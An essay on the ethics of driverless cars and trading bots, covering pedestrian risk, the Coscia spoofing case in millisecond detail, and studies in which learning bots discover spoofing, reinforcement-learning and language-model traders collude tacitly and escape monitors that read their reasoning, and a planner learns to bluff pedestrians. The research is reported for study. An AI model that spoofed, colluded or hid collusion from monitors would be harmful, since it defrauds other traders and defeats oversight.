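Passengers accept a robotaxi's risks by getting in, but pedestrians face those risks without having agreed to them. In 2025, a member of San Francisco's governing board wanted residents to vote on driverless cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025).

Pedestrians never consented to the risk from human drivers either. If everyone exposed to a risk had to consent, one person could stop all traffic by refusing. Sven Ove Hansson suggested a more workable principle in 2003. Under it, everyone has a claim not to be exposed to risk by others, but exposing someone can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

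Driverless cars can meet this condition if they make walking safer. That is another reason to require a positive balance for each group, since a lower total risk does not help people whose own risk has risen.

The objection is stronger in the early stages, when nobody knows whether the cars make walking safer. A company testing a new drug must ask each volunteer first, even if it expects the drug to help, but a company testing a car on a public street can't ask everyone who crosses it, so an elected authority has to decide for them. This is a reasonable substitute for consent only if residents know how safely the cars are driving and can get the permission withdrawn. In California, state agencies license the cars, so people in San Francisco have less say than their exposure to the cars would justify.

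### Why people ask for more than parity

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants and found that many people would want driverless cars to be far safer than the average driver before using one. They attribute this largely to two biases. Most people believe they drive better than average, and people tend to distrust algorithms even when the algorithms outperform humans. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), also complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that we have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

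Believing that one drives better than average is less irrational than it sounds, because a few very dangerous drivers can raise the average risk. Suppose 100 people drive the same distance and the worst ten cause half the deaths. The other 90, as a group, are then 44% safer than the overall average. A car only 10% safer than the overall average would be about 60% more dangerous than the average driver among those 90. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, so a sober driver has good reason to want a car that is much safer than average before letting it drive.

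For a pedestrian, however, the average driver is the right comparison, because pedestrians can't choose to meet only sober drivers. Replacing a random selection of drivers with cars that are 10% safer than average makes crossing the road safer, as long as the improvement extends to pedestrians. But if careful drivers switch first, the cars replace the safest human driving and may make the street more dangerous. RAND's 10% threshold is relative to the average driver, so it is too low unless the cars replace dangerous drivers as often as careful ones.

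Uncertainty is another good reason to ask for a margin. A fleet estimated to be 10% safer could easily be 10% more dangerous, and an update could make it worse. The margin can shrink as the evidence improves.

Distrust of algorithms is harder to defend once there is good evidence that the car is safer. A sober driver might reasonably refuse a car that is 10% safer than average. But if the car is clearly safer than that driver too, refusing it because a computer makes the remaining mistakes puts everyone on the road in more danger. The Ethics Commission would still let people drive themselves if they prefer to, but they can't defend that choice on grounds of safety.

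## How trading bots differ from cars

A trading bot is a program that chooses and places orders in a financial market without a person approving each one. Like a driverless car, it makes choices faster than anyone can supervise them, and a company profits from running it. But road users mostly want to get past each other unhurt, while a bot can profit from another trader's loss, so a norm that works for cars may fail for bots.

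Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of current offers to buy and sell, with their prices. The highest price anyone offers to pay is the best bid, and the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell is the best offer. The exchange makes a trade whenever a buyer's price meets a seller's. A bot reads the book, predicts where the price is going, and places or cancels orders accordingly. Some bots split up a pension fund's large order so that it moves the price less. Others are market makers, which offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices.

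Bots compete partly on speed. Wellman (2016) gives an example in the slides *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*. A New York trader splits an order between several exchanges in New Jersey. The first part reaches the exchange in Weehawken, where faster traders see it and race the rest of the order to the exchanges in Mahwah and Carteret. The faster traders have about 200 microseconds to do this, in which time a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 3 millimetres.

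### Four levels of initiative

In 2017, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and the finance professor Uday Rajan argued that more competent trading bots will take initiative at broader levels. A bot whose goal is profit looks for profitable actions among all those open to it, and a better bot finds actions its makers never considered. Some of these will be illegal, and others will be harmful in ways the law doesn't yet cover. Wellman and Rajan therefore want clearer ethical and legal limits, and regulators who can enforce them.

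Wellman's slides set out four levels, using a bot that does arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences for the same asset.

At level 1, the bot only looks for price differences that already exist. *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) gives the example of a stock that costs $30 in one market and $32 in another, so the bot buys in the first and sells in the second. At level 2, it widens the differences by deliberately moving the market, for instance by spoofing, which is misleading other traders with orders meant to be cancelled. At level 3, it creates new differences by inventing financial products or deliberately splitting trade between more markets. Level 4 is malicious subversion, such as hacking an account to publish false news. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press' Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American shares briefly lost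 more than $100 billion. People did that, but a bot with access to more than an exchange could in principle do the same.

Each level widens the bot's domain of agency. The levels rank how aggressive a bot is, not how much harm it does. Banks often invent financial products, and many are useful. But a level 1 bot that wins the race to Mahwah may add nothing of value. In an earlier simulation, Wellman and Elaine Wah found that this kind of race reduced the total gains from trade. The slides suggest matching orders once a second instead of continuously, so that being a few microseconds faster hardly matters.

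### Two trades in 0.6 seconds

In autumn 2011, the American trader Michael Coscia ran a spoofing program on a European futures exchange. It made $279,920 in six weeks, mostly at the expense of other automated traders, according to City AM's *Regulator fines high frequency trader nearly £600,000 for market manipulation*. Wellman's slides reproduce the record of one cycle by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). When the cycle began, the best bid was 115.86 and the best offer was 115.88.

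| Time (milliseconds) | What the program did | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Offered to buy 17 lots | 115.86 |
| 23 | Offered to sell 122 lots | 115.89 |
| 122 | Offered to sell 85 lots | 115.88 |
| 231 | Offered to sell 54 lots | 115.87 |
| 232–234 | Bought 17 lots | 115.86 |
| 257–265 | Cancelled all 261 lots of sell orders | |
| 294 | Offered to sell 17 lots | 115.88 |
| 316 | Offered to buy 99 lots | 115.82 |
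| 423 | Offered to buy 88 lots | 115.83 |
| 550 | Offered to buy 122 lots | 115.86 |
| 579 | Sold 17 lots | 115.88 |
| 593–609 | Cancelled all 309 lots of buy orders | |

Coscia wanted to buy 17 lots at 115.86. The 261 lots of sell orders, each closer to the best bid than the one before, made it look as if many sellers had arrived and the price was about to fall. Other traders therefore sold at 115.86. The program cancelled every sell order within 31 milliseconds of the purchase. It then used 309 lots of buy orders to push the price back up and sold its 17 lots at 115.88.

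The price suggests that this was Brent crude oil, which trades in lots of 1,000 barrels. If so, the cycle earned $340, and about 820 cycles like it would account for the six weeks' profit. To trade 34 lots, the program posted orders for 570 others that weren't meant to be filled. The careful driver in the UN's guidance takes 1.15 seconds to start braking after noticing a risk, nearly twice as long as the whole cycle.

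Every order in the table looks lawful on its own. Anyone may offer to sell 122 lots and then withdraw the offer, and market makers cancel most of their orders because prices keep changing. US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", so Coscia's intent made his orders illegal.

American prosecutors showed that Coscia had designed the program to spoof, and he went to prison for three years, as the National Law Review reports. The programmer who wrote it testified that Coscia had asked for decoys. The program also cancelled the large orders if anyone started to fill them, which a trader who really wanted to sell 122 lots would not do. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) had already imposed a penalty of $903,176 for deliberate manipulation.

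Such evidence may not exist if a bot learns to spoof by itself, because nobody asked for decoy orders and the company's emails may show only that it wanted higher profits. In their *Editor's Introduction* to the journal issue with Wellman and Rajan's article, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge ask what would count as intentional in such a case. They add that lawmakers wrote most of our rules for human agents, who have intentions and think at human speed.

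One answer is to judge the orders by their effects. Under EU law on market abuse, orders can count as manipulation if they are likely to give a misleading signal about supply or demand, and regulators have to prove intent only in criminal cases. The rule therefore also works for spoofing that a bot has learned. It could also catch honest traders who change their minds, but such traders don't post a large order opposite a small one and cancel it within 31 milliseconds, hundreds of times. Courts could ask whether an honest trader would have sent that sequence of orders, much as Widen and Koopman want them to ask whether a careful driver would have driven as the car did.

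### Bots that learn to mislead

Wang and Wellman built a simulated market in 2017 to study when spoofing works, and *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) developed it further. The traders buy and sell one asset whose true value keeps changing, and each gets only an imprecise estimate of that value. Some ignore the order book, while others use it to learn which prices other traders are likely to accept. The researchers simulated many combinations of strategies and looked for stable ones, in which no trader would gain by switching strategies.

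Without a spoofer, traders in many of the simulated markets benefited from learning from the order book, which also made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade. But a simple spoofer could mislead these traders and push the price in the intended direction. When traders could adjust, fewer relied on the book. Some still did, so spoofing continued to work, and the total gains from trade fell. Spoofing therefore also harms traders who aren't fooled, because everyone loses some of the benefit of a trustworthy order book.

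The researchers wrote this spoofer themselves, so the model doesn't show that a bot would learn to spoof. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tests whether one would. The experiment started with a hand-written spoofer in a market of 500 traders who bid more or less at random, 500 who traded on their own estimates of the asset's value, and 10 fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. Across 1,160 simulated market days, spoofing harmed the fast traders, and larger fake orders did more harm up to a limit. A learning bot whose only goal was profit then replaced the hand-written spoofer and discovered spoofing by itself. When its rewards included a penalty for sequences of orders that resembled spoofing, it stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

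This result is encouraging, but the penalty depended on a detector trained on examples of spoofing. A bot might find a way to mislead traders that doesn't resemble those examples.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which the algorithm's actions are manipulative only because of the order in which it takes them. They argue that this can happen with any learning algorithm and that conditions on the American exchange Nasdaq favour it, but they do not show that bots there have learned to do it. Wellman told Kumar in 2016 that outsiders didn't know how much manipulation was automated, and that regulators were "really outgunned" technologically.

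Changing the market can make spoofing less attractive without anyone having to detect it. Wang and colleagues propose hiding the few best prices on each side of the order book, which makes it harder to place a convincing fake order. They found that a spoofer who tried to discover the hidden prices would lose more than it gained, but honest traders also see less. *The Effect of Liquidity* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that spoofing is much less profitable, and does less harm to others, in markets with plenty of genuine orders.

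### Bots that learn to hold back

Bots can also harm other traders by competing less with each other. Suppose two bots know that an asset is worth more than the market expects. The more they buy, the more the price rises, and the less each of them earns per unit:

profit = (v − p) × x, where p = λ × total orders

Here x is the bot's own order, v is how much more the asset is worth than expected, and p is how far the price has risen. The number λ measures how strongly orders move the price.

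If each bot orders the amount that is best for it given the other's order, each earns a profit of, say, 100. If both order a quarter less, the price rises less and each earns 112.5. But if only one orders a quarter less and the other orders whatever is then most profitable for it, the first earns about 84 and the second about 127. Each bot can therefore earn more by ordering more while the other holds back, and economists usually expect such an arrangement to last only if the bots punish cheating.

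Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning bots end up holding back anyway. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a bot keeps a score, Q, for each possible order in each situation. After every trade it updates one score:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

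The learning rate α was 0.01, so each trade changed the score only slightly. The discount factor ρ was 0.95, so future profits mattered almost as much as current ones. The bots mostly chose the order with the highest score but sometimes tried a random one, less often as the run went on. They couldn't communicate and weren't programmed to cooperate. Each of the main experiments had two bots and 1,000 separate runs.

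In a market with little random trading, the bots got about 75% of the way from competitive profits to those of a perfect cartel, or about 10% more profit than competition would have given them. When the researchers disturbed the price slightly, nothing happened, but after a larger disturbance both bots traded aggressively for about two rounds before holding back again, as if one had cheated and the other had punished it. When the researchers removed the previous price from the information the bots could use, the extra profits disappeared. This is strong evidence that the bots were using the price to monitor each other.

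In a market with a lot of random trading, the bots also placed smaller orders, but without any punishment. Suppose a large order is worth 10 and a small one 9. If bad luck lowers the bot's score for the large order to 8, the bot switches to the small one and rarely corrects the score, because it rarely places a large order again. If good luck raises the score to 12, the bot keeps placing large orders and the score falls back to 10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the bots become too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". This caution benefits both bots. In either kind of market, the other traders get less accurate prices and find it harder to trade without moving the price.

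Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while by the Wharton paper's own account the bots had no agreement, communication or intent. This objection to the word is fair, and it matters legally because liability under competition law mostly depends on communication or shared intent. But the bots' behavior still leaves other traders worse off.

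The remedy depends partly on whether the bots would punish a cheater. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one bot in the copy to trade more aggressively for one round, and compared the other bot's behavior in the two markets. Their Q-learners had closed 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel, yet the other bot didn't react, and cheating was profitable. A rival could therefore break up this arrangement by trading more aggressively. This is consistent with Dou and colleagues, who expect punishment only where prices reveal enough about what the other bots did.

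Dou and colleagues' bots needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to reach stable strategies. At one round a second during American trading hours, even 20 million would take more than three years. Firms can train bots faster in simulators, as car companies do, but a simulator would need realistic rivals for a bot to learn to collude with them. Frick (2026) shows in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a newer learning method can produce collusion within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the learned punishments made cheating for one round unprofitable. Those programs set prices for goods, which is an easier setting, so slow learning gives financial markets some protection, but perhaps not for long.

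Bots based on language models behave less predictably. Tran and Yu gave several of them a plain description of the trading market that didn't mention competition or collusion. On a scale where 0 is competitive trading and 1 is a cartel, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to 0, whether or not there was much other trading. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 in a market with little other trading and 1.37 in one with a lot. Both scores arose because it ignored how much its own orders would move the price, not because it was colluding, although the result in the busier market resembled a cartel's.

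*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested language models as sellers in a simulated auction. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of such research, the models colluded much more when they could message each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it. The survey also warns that monitors can't rely on the models' written reasoning to detect collusion and notes that few studies have observed these bots trading with each other in a live market.

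### When many bots fail together

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At one point the Dow Jones index was down by about 9%. US regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to an investment company selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts on a share index. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

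Each program may have done roughly what its makers intended, and testing any one of them alone would not have revealed the feedback between them. Some market makers had also been meeting their duty to quote prices by posting absurd offers, such as an offer to buy at one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. When the serious orders disappeared, trades happened at those prices. Regulators banned such quotes later that year.

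Knight Capital failed in a different way on August 1, 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers, and an old, unused function on that server began sending orders and could not stop. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made them do the same. Kumar writes that the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes and blames one line of code, which oversimplifies the cause. The firm bore most of the loss, and some of the traders on the other side made money.

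Researchers disagree about how often bots destabilise prices on a smaller scale. Wellman's slides cite a study that counted 18,520 extreme price movements in five years, or about 15 per trading day, all too fast for people to react to. The study attributed them to interactions between algorithms, but other researchers pointed to a type of order that lets a trader bypass the usual search for the best price.

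Regulators have responded mainly by limiting orders and requiring ways to stop them. In the United States, brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits before they reach an exchange, and exchanges reject trades too far from a stock's recent price. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms to test their algorithms, review them every year, monitor their own trading for manipulation, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. These rules would probably have contained Knight's failure. None of them is aimed at bots that independently learn to hold back, and a firm may not discover this behavior by testing its own bot, because it depends on how other firms' bots behave.

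Similar bots increase both risks. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of language-model traders, warns that models trained on similar financial texts may react alike and contribute to flash crashes, though it presents this as plausible, not observed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that an older finding, that markets can work well even with naive traders, assumes the traders' mistakes are independent and so can cancel out.

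Variety also seems to weaken collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language models set prices for goods. Similar models kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when some models were more patient than others, and to 7% when they had access to different data. Using a larger and a smaller model together did not weaken collusion.

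### Which differences are of kind

Driving and trading both involve cooperation and competition, so they differ less in this respect than they may seem to. Kuipers (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, argues that ethics has the same function for cars, trading systems and people, which is to encourage interactions that leave people better off overall. Voluntary trade is one of the main examples Kuipers gives. Cars also compete, as when two lanes merge and only one car can take the gap. Similarly, a passenger who saves six seconds because the car passes a cyclist closely gains at the cyclist's expense.

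The harm still comes about differently in the two cases. Coscia's program made money only because other traders believed its orders. A car that passes too close to a cyclist gains nothing from frightening the cyclist, and would arrive just as early if the cyclist hadn't noticed. In the terms of the doctrine of double effect, misleading the traders was a means to the profit, while the danger to the cyclist is a side effect of saving time. These are different kinds of wrong, but a car could commit either. It could approach a crossing without slowing so that a pedestrian stays on the kerb, although it would brake if she stepped out. Like a spoofer, it would gain by giving a false signal of what it will do. A planner rewarded for saving time could learn to do this from simulated pedestrians who always give way.

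Trading bots also differ in kind from cars because the harm from a single trading event can be undone. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at extreme prices, and a court can order a spoofer to repay money, but nobody can undo a collision. Learning by trial and error is therefore easier to justify in a market than on a street, provided that the firm can pay for its mistakes. However, a large enough financial crisis also does lasting damage, because people lose jobs and homes.

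Trading bots and cars differ only in degree in how visible their harm is. The traders who lost $340 to one of Coscia's cycles probably never noticed, and the drivers of small cars in Goodall's motorway example wouldn't notice their extra risk either. Regulators have one advantage in markets, because exchanges record every order. The FCA could reconstruct what Coscia did to the millisecond, while NHTSA depends largely on Waymo's own data to learn what its car did in Santa Monica. But markets have no measure of harm comparable to injuries per million miles.

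A car can only steer, brake, accelerate and signal, within the limits of physics. A bot confined to an exchange has even fewer basic actions: placing, changing and cancelling orders. Its strategies are hard to list because these actions can have very different effects on what other traders believe. A car's learned planner can similarly find loopholes, such as keeping 1.5 metres from a cyclist while soaking them. Up to level 2, therefore, bots and cars differ in degree. At levels 3 and 4, a bot changes the market itself or acts outside it, and a planner that only chooses trajectories can't do either.

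How much intent matters depends more on the law than on whether the machine is a car or a trading bot. We can judge most driving by watching it, but a single spoof order looks like an honest one. Similarly, a car that bluffs at a crossing looks, on any one occasion, like a car about to brake late. A long record of orders can reveal spoofing, however, and European regulators already judge orders by the signals they give.

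Trading bots are harder to test than cars because other traders respond to a bot's actions and profit from its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues compare spoofing with the altered images that researchers use to fool image-recognition software, including software that reads road signs. Fooling a trading bot makes money, while few people have much to gain from fooling a car. Pedestrians also adapt, for instance by stepping out more boldly once they know that driverless cars stop, so road tests become outdated too. But a car's braking distance on wet tarmac stays the same however closely other drivers study it. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that a successful test is a less reliable guide to next year's performance for a trading strategy than for a car.

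Most crashes involve a few people in one place, while a failure in one market can spread to others within seconds. This difference is smaller when cars share software, because many can fail together, as when many Waymo cars stopped at once during the San Francisco power cut. Stopping everything also works better in a market than on the road. An exchange can pause trading for five seconds, and a firm can cancel its orders immediately, though it still has to deal with what it has already bought. If a company stops all its cars where they are, some will be in front of a fire engine or in the fast lane of a motorway, so a fleet needs a safe way to clear the road before it shuts down.

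## What the car case shows about machine ethics

Writers on machine ethics were using driverless vehicles, at first trains, as an example before any driverless car carried passengers. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) pointed out that driverless train systems might have to choose in a split second between tracks with people on them, and argued that it was time to start adding ethical decision making to computers and robots. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) cited the Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, as one sign of what machines would soon be doing. *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2017) describes driverless cars as "the archetypal autonomous machines".

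Trains are a poor example for machine ethics, even though they are closer to the trolley problem than cars are. Fisher, List and colleagues write in *Engineering Moral Machines* that operators keep automated trains safe by running them only in strictly controlled environments. Fences and platform doors keep people off the tracks, so a choice between people hardly ever arises. Cars are a better example because a whole city cannot be fenced off, and because most adults know from experience what driving involves.

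If the number of potential victims is what matters, driverless cars get too much attention in machine ethics. Wendell Wallach argued in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, published in Philosophy Now, that computers were most likely to harm a number of people by controlling power grids, financial networks or weapons. But cars are an unusually good source of evidence, because crash counts, recall reports and the code of at least one planner are public. Outsiders can check claims about machine ethics against them, which they could not easily do with a weapon.

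### Law and owners' choices

Allen and colleagues argued that machines will need "ethical subroutines" as they work in more settings without supervision. Anderson and Anderson similarly wanted machines to represent ethical principles explicitly. Driving supports their starting point, because no engineer can foresee every narrow street with a cyclist and a parked van. But general priorities and good estimates may be enough to handle such cases, without the car having to reason about ethics.

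Etzioni and Etzioni think there is little need to teach machines ethics. Society settles some moral questions by law, such as whether to stop at a stop sign, and a car only has to comply. Society leaves other questions to individuals, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker. Etzioni and Etzioni propose an "ethics bot" for these, a program that infers its owner's values from evidence such as purchases and donations and instructs the car accordingly. A simple example is Nest's thermostat, which observes a household for a week and then sets the temperature to suit the people in it. In the rare crashes that neither the law nor the owner's values cover, they think the car should choose at random whom to harm, and no-fault insurance should compensate the victim.

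This works well for stop signs. Regulators could stop Tesla's cars from rolling through them without anyone teaching the cars why stopping matters. But it doesn't work for choices that the law leaves open and that put someone else at risk, such as how much room to give a pedestrian. The law often requires cars to yield, but Etzioni and Etzioni would let the ethics bot decide whether to stay close to the legal minimum or leave a wide margin. A robotaxi has no owner on board, and even when a car does, the pedestrian bears most of the risk of a narrow margin, so the owner's values are the wrong ones to consult.

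Etzioni and Etzioni reply to a similar worry that society leaves a choice to individuals only if it has judged the choice not to be significantly harmful. Traffic law is a counterexample. It leaves many speeds and distances open because it also requires drivers to take care. Someone has to work out what care means for a driverless car, which is a large part of the work they hoped to avoid. Choosing at random is also worse than braking in the lane, because it would make some cars swerve dangerously for no reason.

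### Safety instead of ethics

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), Yampolskiy calls machine ethics the wrong approach. He argues that ethical norms differ between people, so no code could satisfy everyone, and that a machine only as moral as a human would sometimes act immorally. He wants engineers to build machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" instead. In Muehlhauser's interview *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy compares this to product design, where the questions are whether the system follows its formal specification and who is liable if it fails.

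Regulators already largely treat driverless cars this way. Waymo's recall reports describe a defect, its cause and a remedy, much as a recall report for faulty brakes would. But someone has to decide what goes into the specification. Telling engineers to make the car safe doesn't tell them how to divide risk between a cyclist and an oncoming driver. Countries have adopted passing distances despite disagreement about ethics. If such disagreement were a good reason to keep norms out of cars, it would also be a reason to have no traffic law, yet Yampolskiy wants machines to obey traffic law.

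Yampolskiy adds that a machine should never be in a position to end a human life. Taken literally, this would rule out driverless cars, since a car is in that position whenever it passes a pedestrian.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) give a more detailed critique in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They define these agents as robots that reason morally without a person's input at the time, and about more than safety. Supporters say that such robots are inevitable, will prevent harm, can cope with complex situations, will win public trust, can refuse immoral uses, will reason better than people, and will teach us about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject all of these reasons. Lifts and lawnmowers can hurt people too, but we make them safer with door sensors and blade guards rather than moral reasoning. If a machine is too complex to predict, we can restrict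 where it operates, just as the program AlphaGo makes moves nobody can predict but can only play Go.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reply with driverless cars as their main counterexample. They argue that safety is not enough if a machine can let harm happen by doing nothing, has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or faces a conflict between safety and a value such as a patient's autonomy. In such cases a machine may have to make the moral decision itself, especially when there is no time to ask a person. Their examples of cars weighing one person's safety against another's are trolley-style crashes, which critics can dismiss as rare. Passing a cyclist would have been a better example, because cars do it routinely.

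Restricting where driverless cars operate helps only to a limited extent. Robbins has since suggested zones with special road markings and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. An operational design domain is a much weaker restriction, since one that covers city streets still includes cyclists.

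Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also point out that a machine can work in a life-or-death setting without making the moral decisions. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack. Waymo's remote staff have a role similar to the operator's when a car is stationary, although in Austin a worker's wrong answer led a car to pass a school bus. There is no time to consult remote staff while a car is passing someone.

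The critics are right to distrust the claim that machines will reason better than people. Waymo's low crash rate is evidence of constant attention and quick reactions, and a car could have both without any moral reasoning. The critics are also right that the word "moral" can mislead the public. But their remedy, a moratorium on selling robots that "claim" to have ethical reasoning skills, would be easy to evade, because a company could sell the Munich planner as risk management without changing its code.

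Part of this disagreement is about the definition of "artificial moral agent". In a joint response, Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) include machines that are only implicitly ethical, so a car with automatic emergency braking could already qualify.

### Whether implicit ethics is enough

Many people who want safe cars but not moral ones would be content with implicit ethics, a design that prevents certain wrongs without representing right and wrong. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group because this maximises happiness. They think this car would go beyond implicit ethics and be an explicit ethical agent, though a simplistic one.

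Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, draw the line elsewhere. For them, what matters is whether we rely on the machine's own decisions. A machine meets an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate it. If a toaster electrocutes someone, it has malfunctioned, however clever it is in other ways. Explicit agency has two conditions:

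- Some theory of which actions are ethical predicts the machine's behaviour better than any other known theory.
- Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

Their formal version compares three sets of actions: those the machine treats as permitted, those that really are permitted, and those that would be defects because the maker ruled them out. An implicit agent treats actions as permitted only if they really are, those actions are all ethically equivalent, and anything else it did would be a defect. An explicit agent has at least one possible action that is wrong but not a defect, and it must also group its options in a way that matches their ethical differences.

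A planner with a guaranteed minimum gap is implicit, at least with respect to the gap. A planner that weighs the risks to a cyclist, a passenger and an oncoming driver is harder to classify. Its maker can promise that it will weigh those risks, but not that it will never underestimate the cyclist's risk and pass too close. Such a pass could be wrong without being a defect, which suggests that the planner is explicit. But Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also write that a machine that only maximises a given utility function is implicit, because it does no autonomous reasoning about ethics. By that test the planner is implicit, however many people's risks it weighs.

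Under their conditions, a planner would change from explicit to implicit if engineers proved that it always leaves enough room, even if its code stayed the same. The distinction therefore describes what a maker can promise better than how a car decides.

What a maker can promise matters in law. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that product liability works for implicit agents, while explicit agents call for a standard of due care that applies to the machine's own behaviour. Widen and Koopman would apply such a standard to any driverless car and make the manufacturer pay, so a court wouldn't have to classify the planner first. Their approach is safer, because Dyrkolbotn and colleagues suggest that the machine's own decision could be culpable if its developers did their best, and a company might use this as an excuse.

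Their example of a car that needs explicit agency is one that breaks a traffic rule to greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident. But people can provide for this case in advance by writing a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above staying behind painted lines. The car then needs good risk estimates, but it doesn't have to make a moral judgement of its own.

Implicit ethics is therefore enough for cars in nearly all driving if the term includes planners that weigh people's risks using priorities a public authority has set. Fixed limits alone aren't enough, because two trajectories can satisfy every limit and still divide the risk very differently.

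### Learning from conduct or from judgements

Machine ethics has two main research programmes, which Fisher and colleagues call constraint-based and training approaches. In the constraint-based approach, people write principles that the machine must follow. In the training approach, the machine learns from examples. Written principles can be formally verified, but they are often vague and can conflict. Training needs no complete theory, but it is slow and error-prone, and the trained machine may be unable to explain its choices.

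Driving gives some support to both written norms and learned models. Written norms have worked best when they are simple and a lot depends on them, such as a minimum gap that an independent program can check. Learned models work better on streets that nobody described in advance. The main objection to learning comes from Etzioni and Etzioni, who argue that watching people teaches a machine "not what is ethical, but what is common".

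This objection applies to learning from what people do. A machine can also learn from what people judge to be right, and Anderson and Anderson built one that did. It derived a principle from examples of correct ethical judgements in a limited domain, then used that principle to guide its own behaviour. Their *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, in Philosophy Now, traces the method to John Rawls, who proposed generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases, and repeating until principle and intuition agree. Formosa and Ryan report the Andersons' claim that their medical program led them to a principle nobody had explicitly stated before. People can read and dispute such a principle, which is much harder to do with a network trained on recordings.

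Geisslinger similarly used a survey of people's choices between risks to derive weights for driving. Developers could also show recorded passes to cyclists and driving examiners, ask which ones were acceptable, and train a planner on the answers. People would probably agree about most passes, although Fisher and colleagues warn that even moral philosophers often disagree about the correct judgements. A regulator could see from the disputed passes where the norm needs more work.

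### Is there a moral theory in the weights?

Engineers have produced working norms for driving without settling on a moral theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept that a car should wait for a school bus, for different reasons. Fisher and colleagues explain that a moral theory specifies both how to act and why, and that rival theories can recommend the same actions. They leave open whether a machine also needs to act for the right reasons.

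One could object that the engineers chose a theory and hid it in the weights. Work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, which Fisher and colleagues describe, partly supports this objection. A large class of moral theories can be split into two parts: which properties of the options matter in a given context, and how combinations of those properties rank against each other. In a cost function, the terms likewise determine what matters, and the weights determine how much. An engineer who leaves out a term for splashing cyclists has treated splashing as morally irrelevant.

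Adding up harms is also a moral choice. Fisher and colleagues retell an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in a television transmitter room. He is getting extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. A planner that adds up everyone's small inconveniences would leave Jones there until the match is over if the audience were large enough, but a planner with a constraint against leaving someone in such pain would rescue him however many people were watching.

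No planner is morally neutral, but engineers didn't need to settle on a moral theory before building one. A planner's weights determine what the car does without including the moral reasons for it, so people with different theories can accept the same weights as long as they agree on what the car should do in the cases that come up. Where they disagree, for instance about whether to accept more total risk so that it is shared more equally, a public authority can set a compromise, as it does with speed limits.

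The complaint about hiding is fair if a company keeps the weights in its cost function secret. Fisher and colleagues report on a seminar that supported "ethical black boxes", which would record how a machine reached its decisions. After a crash, investigators could see which term in the cost function had determined the car's action.

### Machines that can do far more than drive

*Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) argues that much of machine ethics assumes that machines are limited and operate in a society that people control. It identifies four assumptions that may fail for a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The middle column of the table applies each assumption to cars.

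| Assumption | Driverless cars | A superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People design the machine, and it can't alter its own design | Holds | Must not want to rewrite its own goals |
| People are more powerful, so they can induce it to cooperate | Holds, though the incentives work on the company | Must want the same outcomes as people for their own sake |
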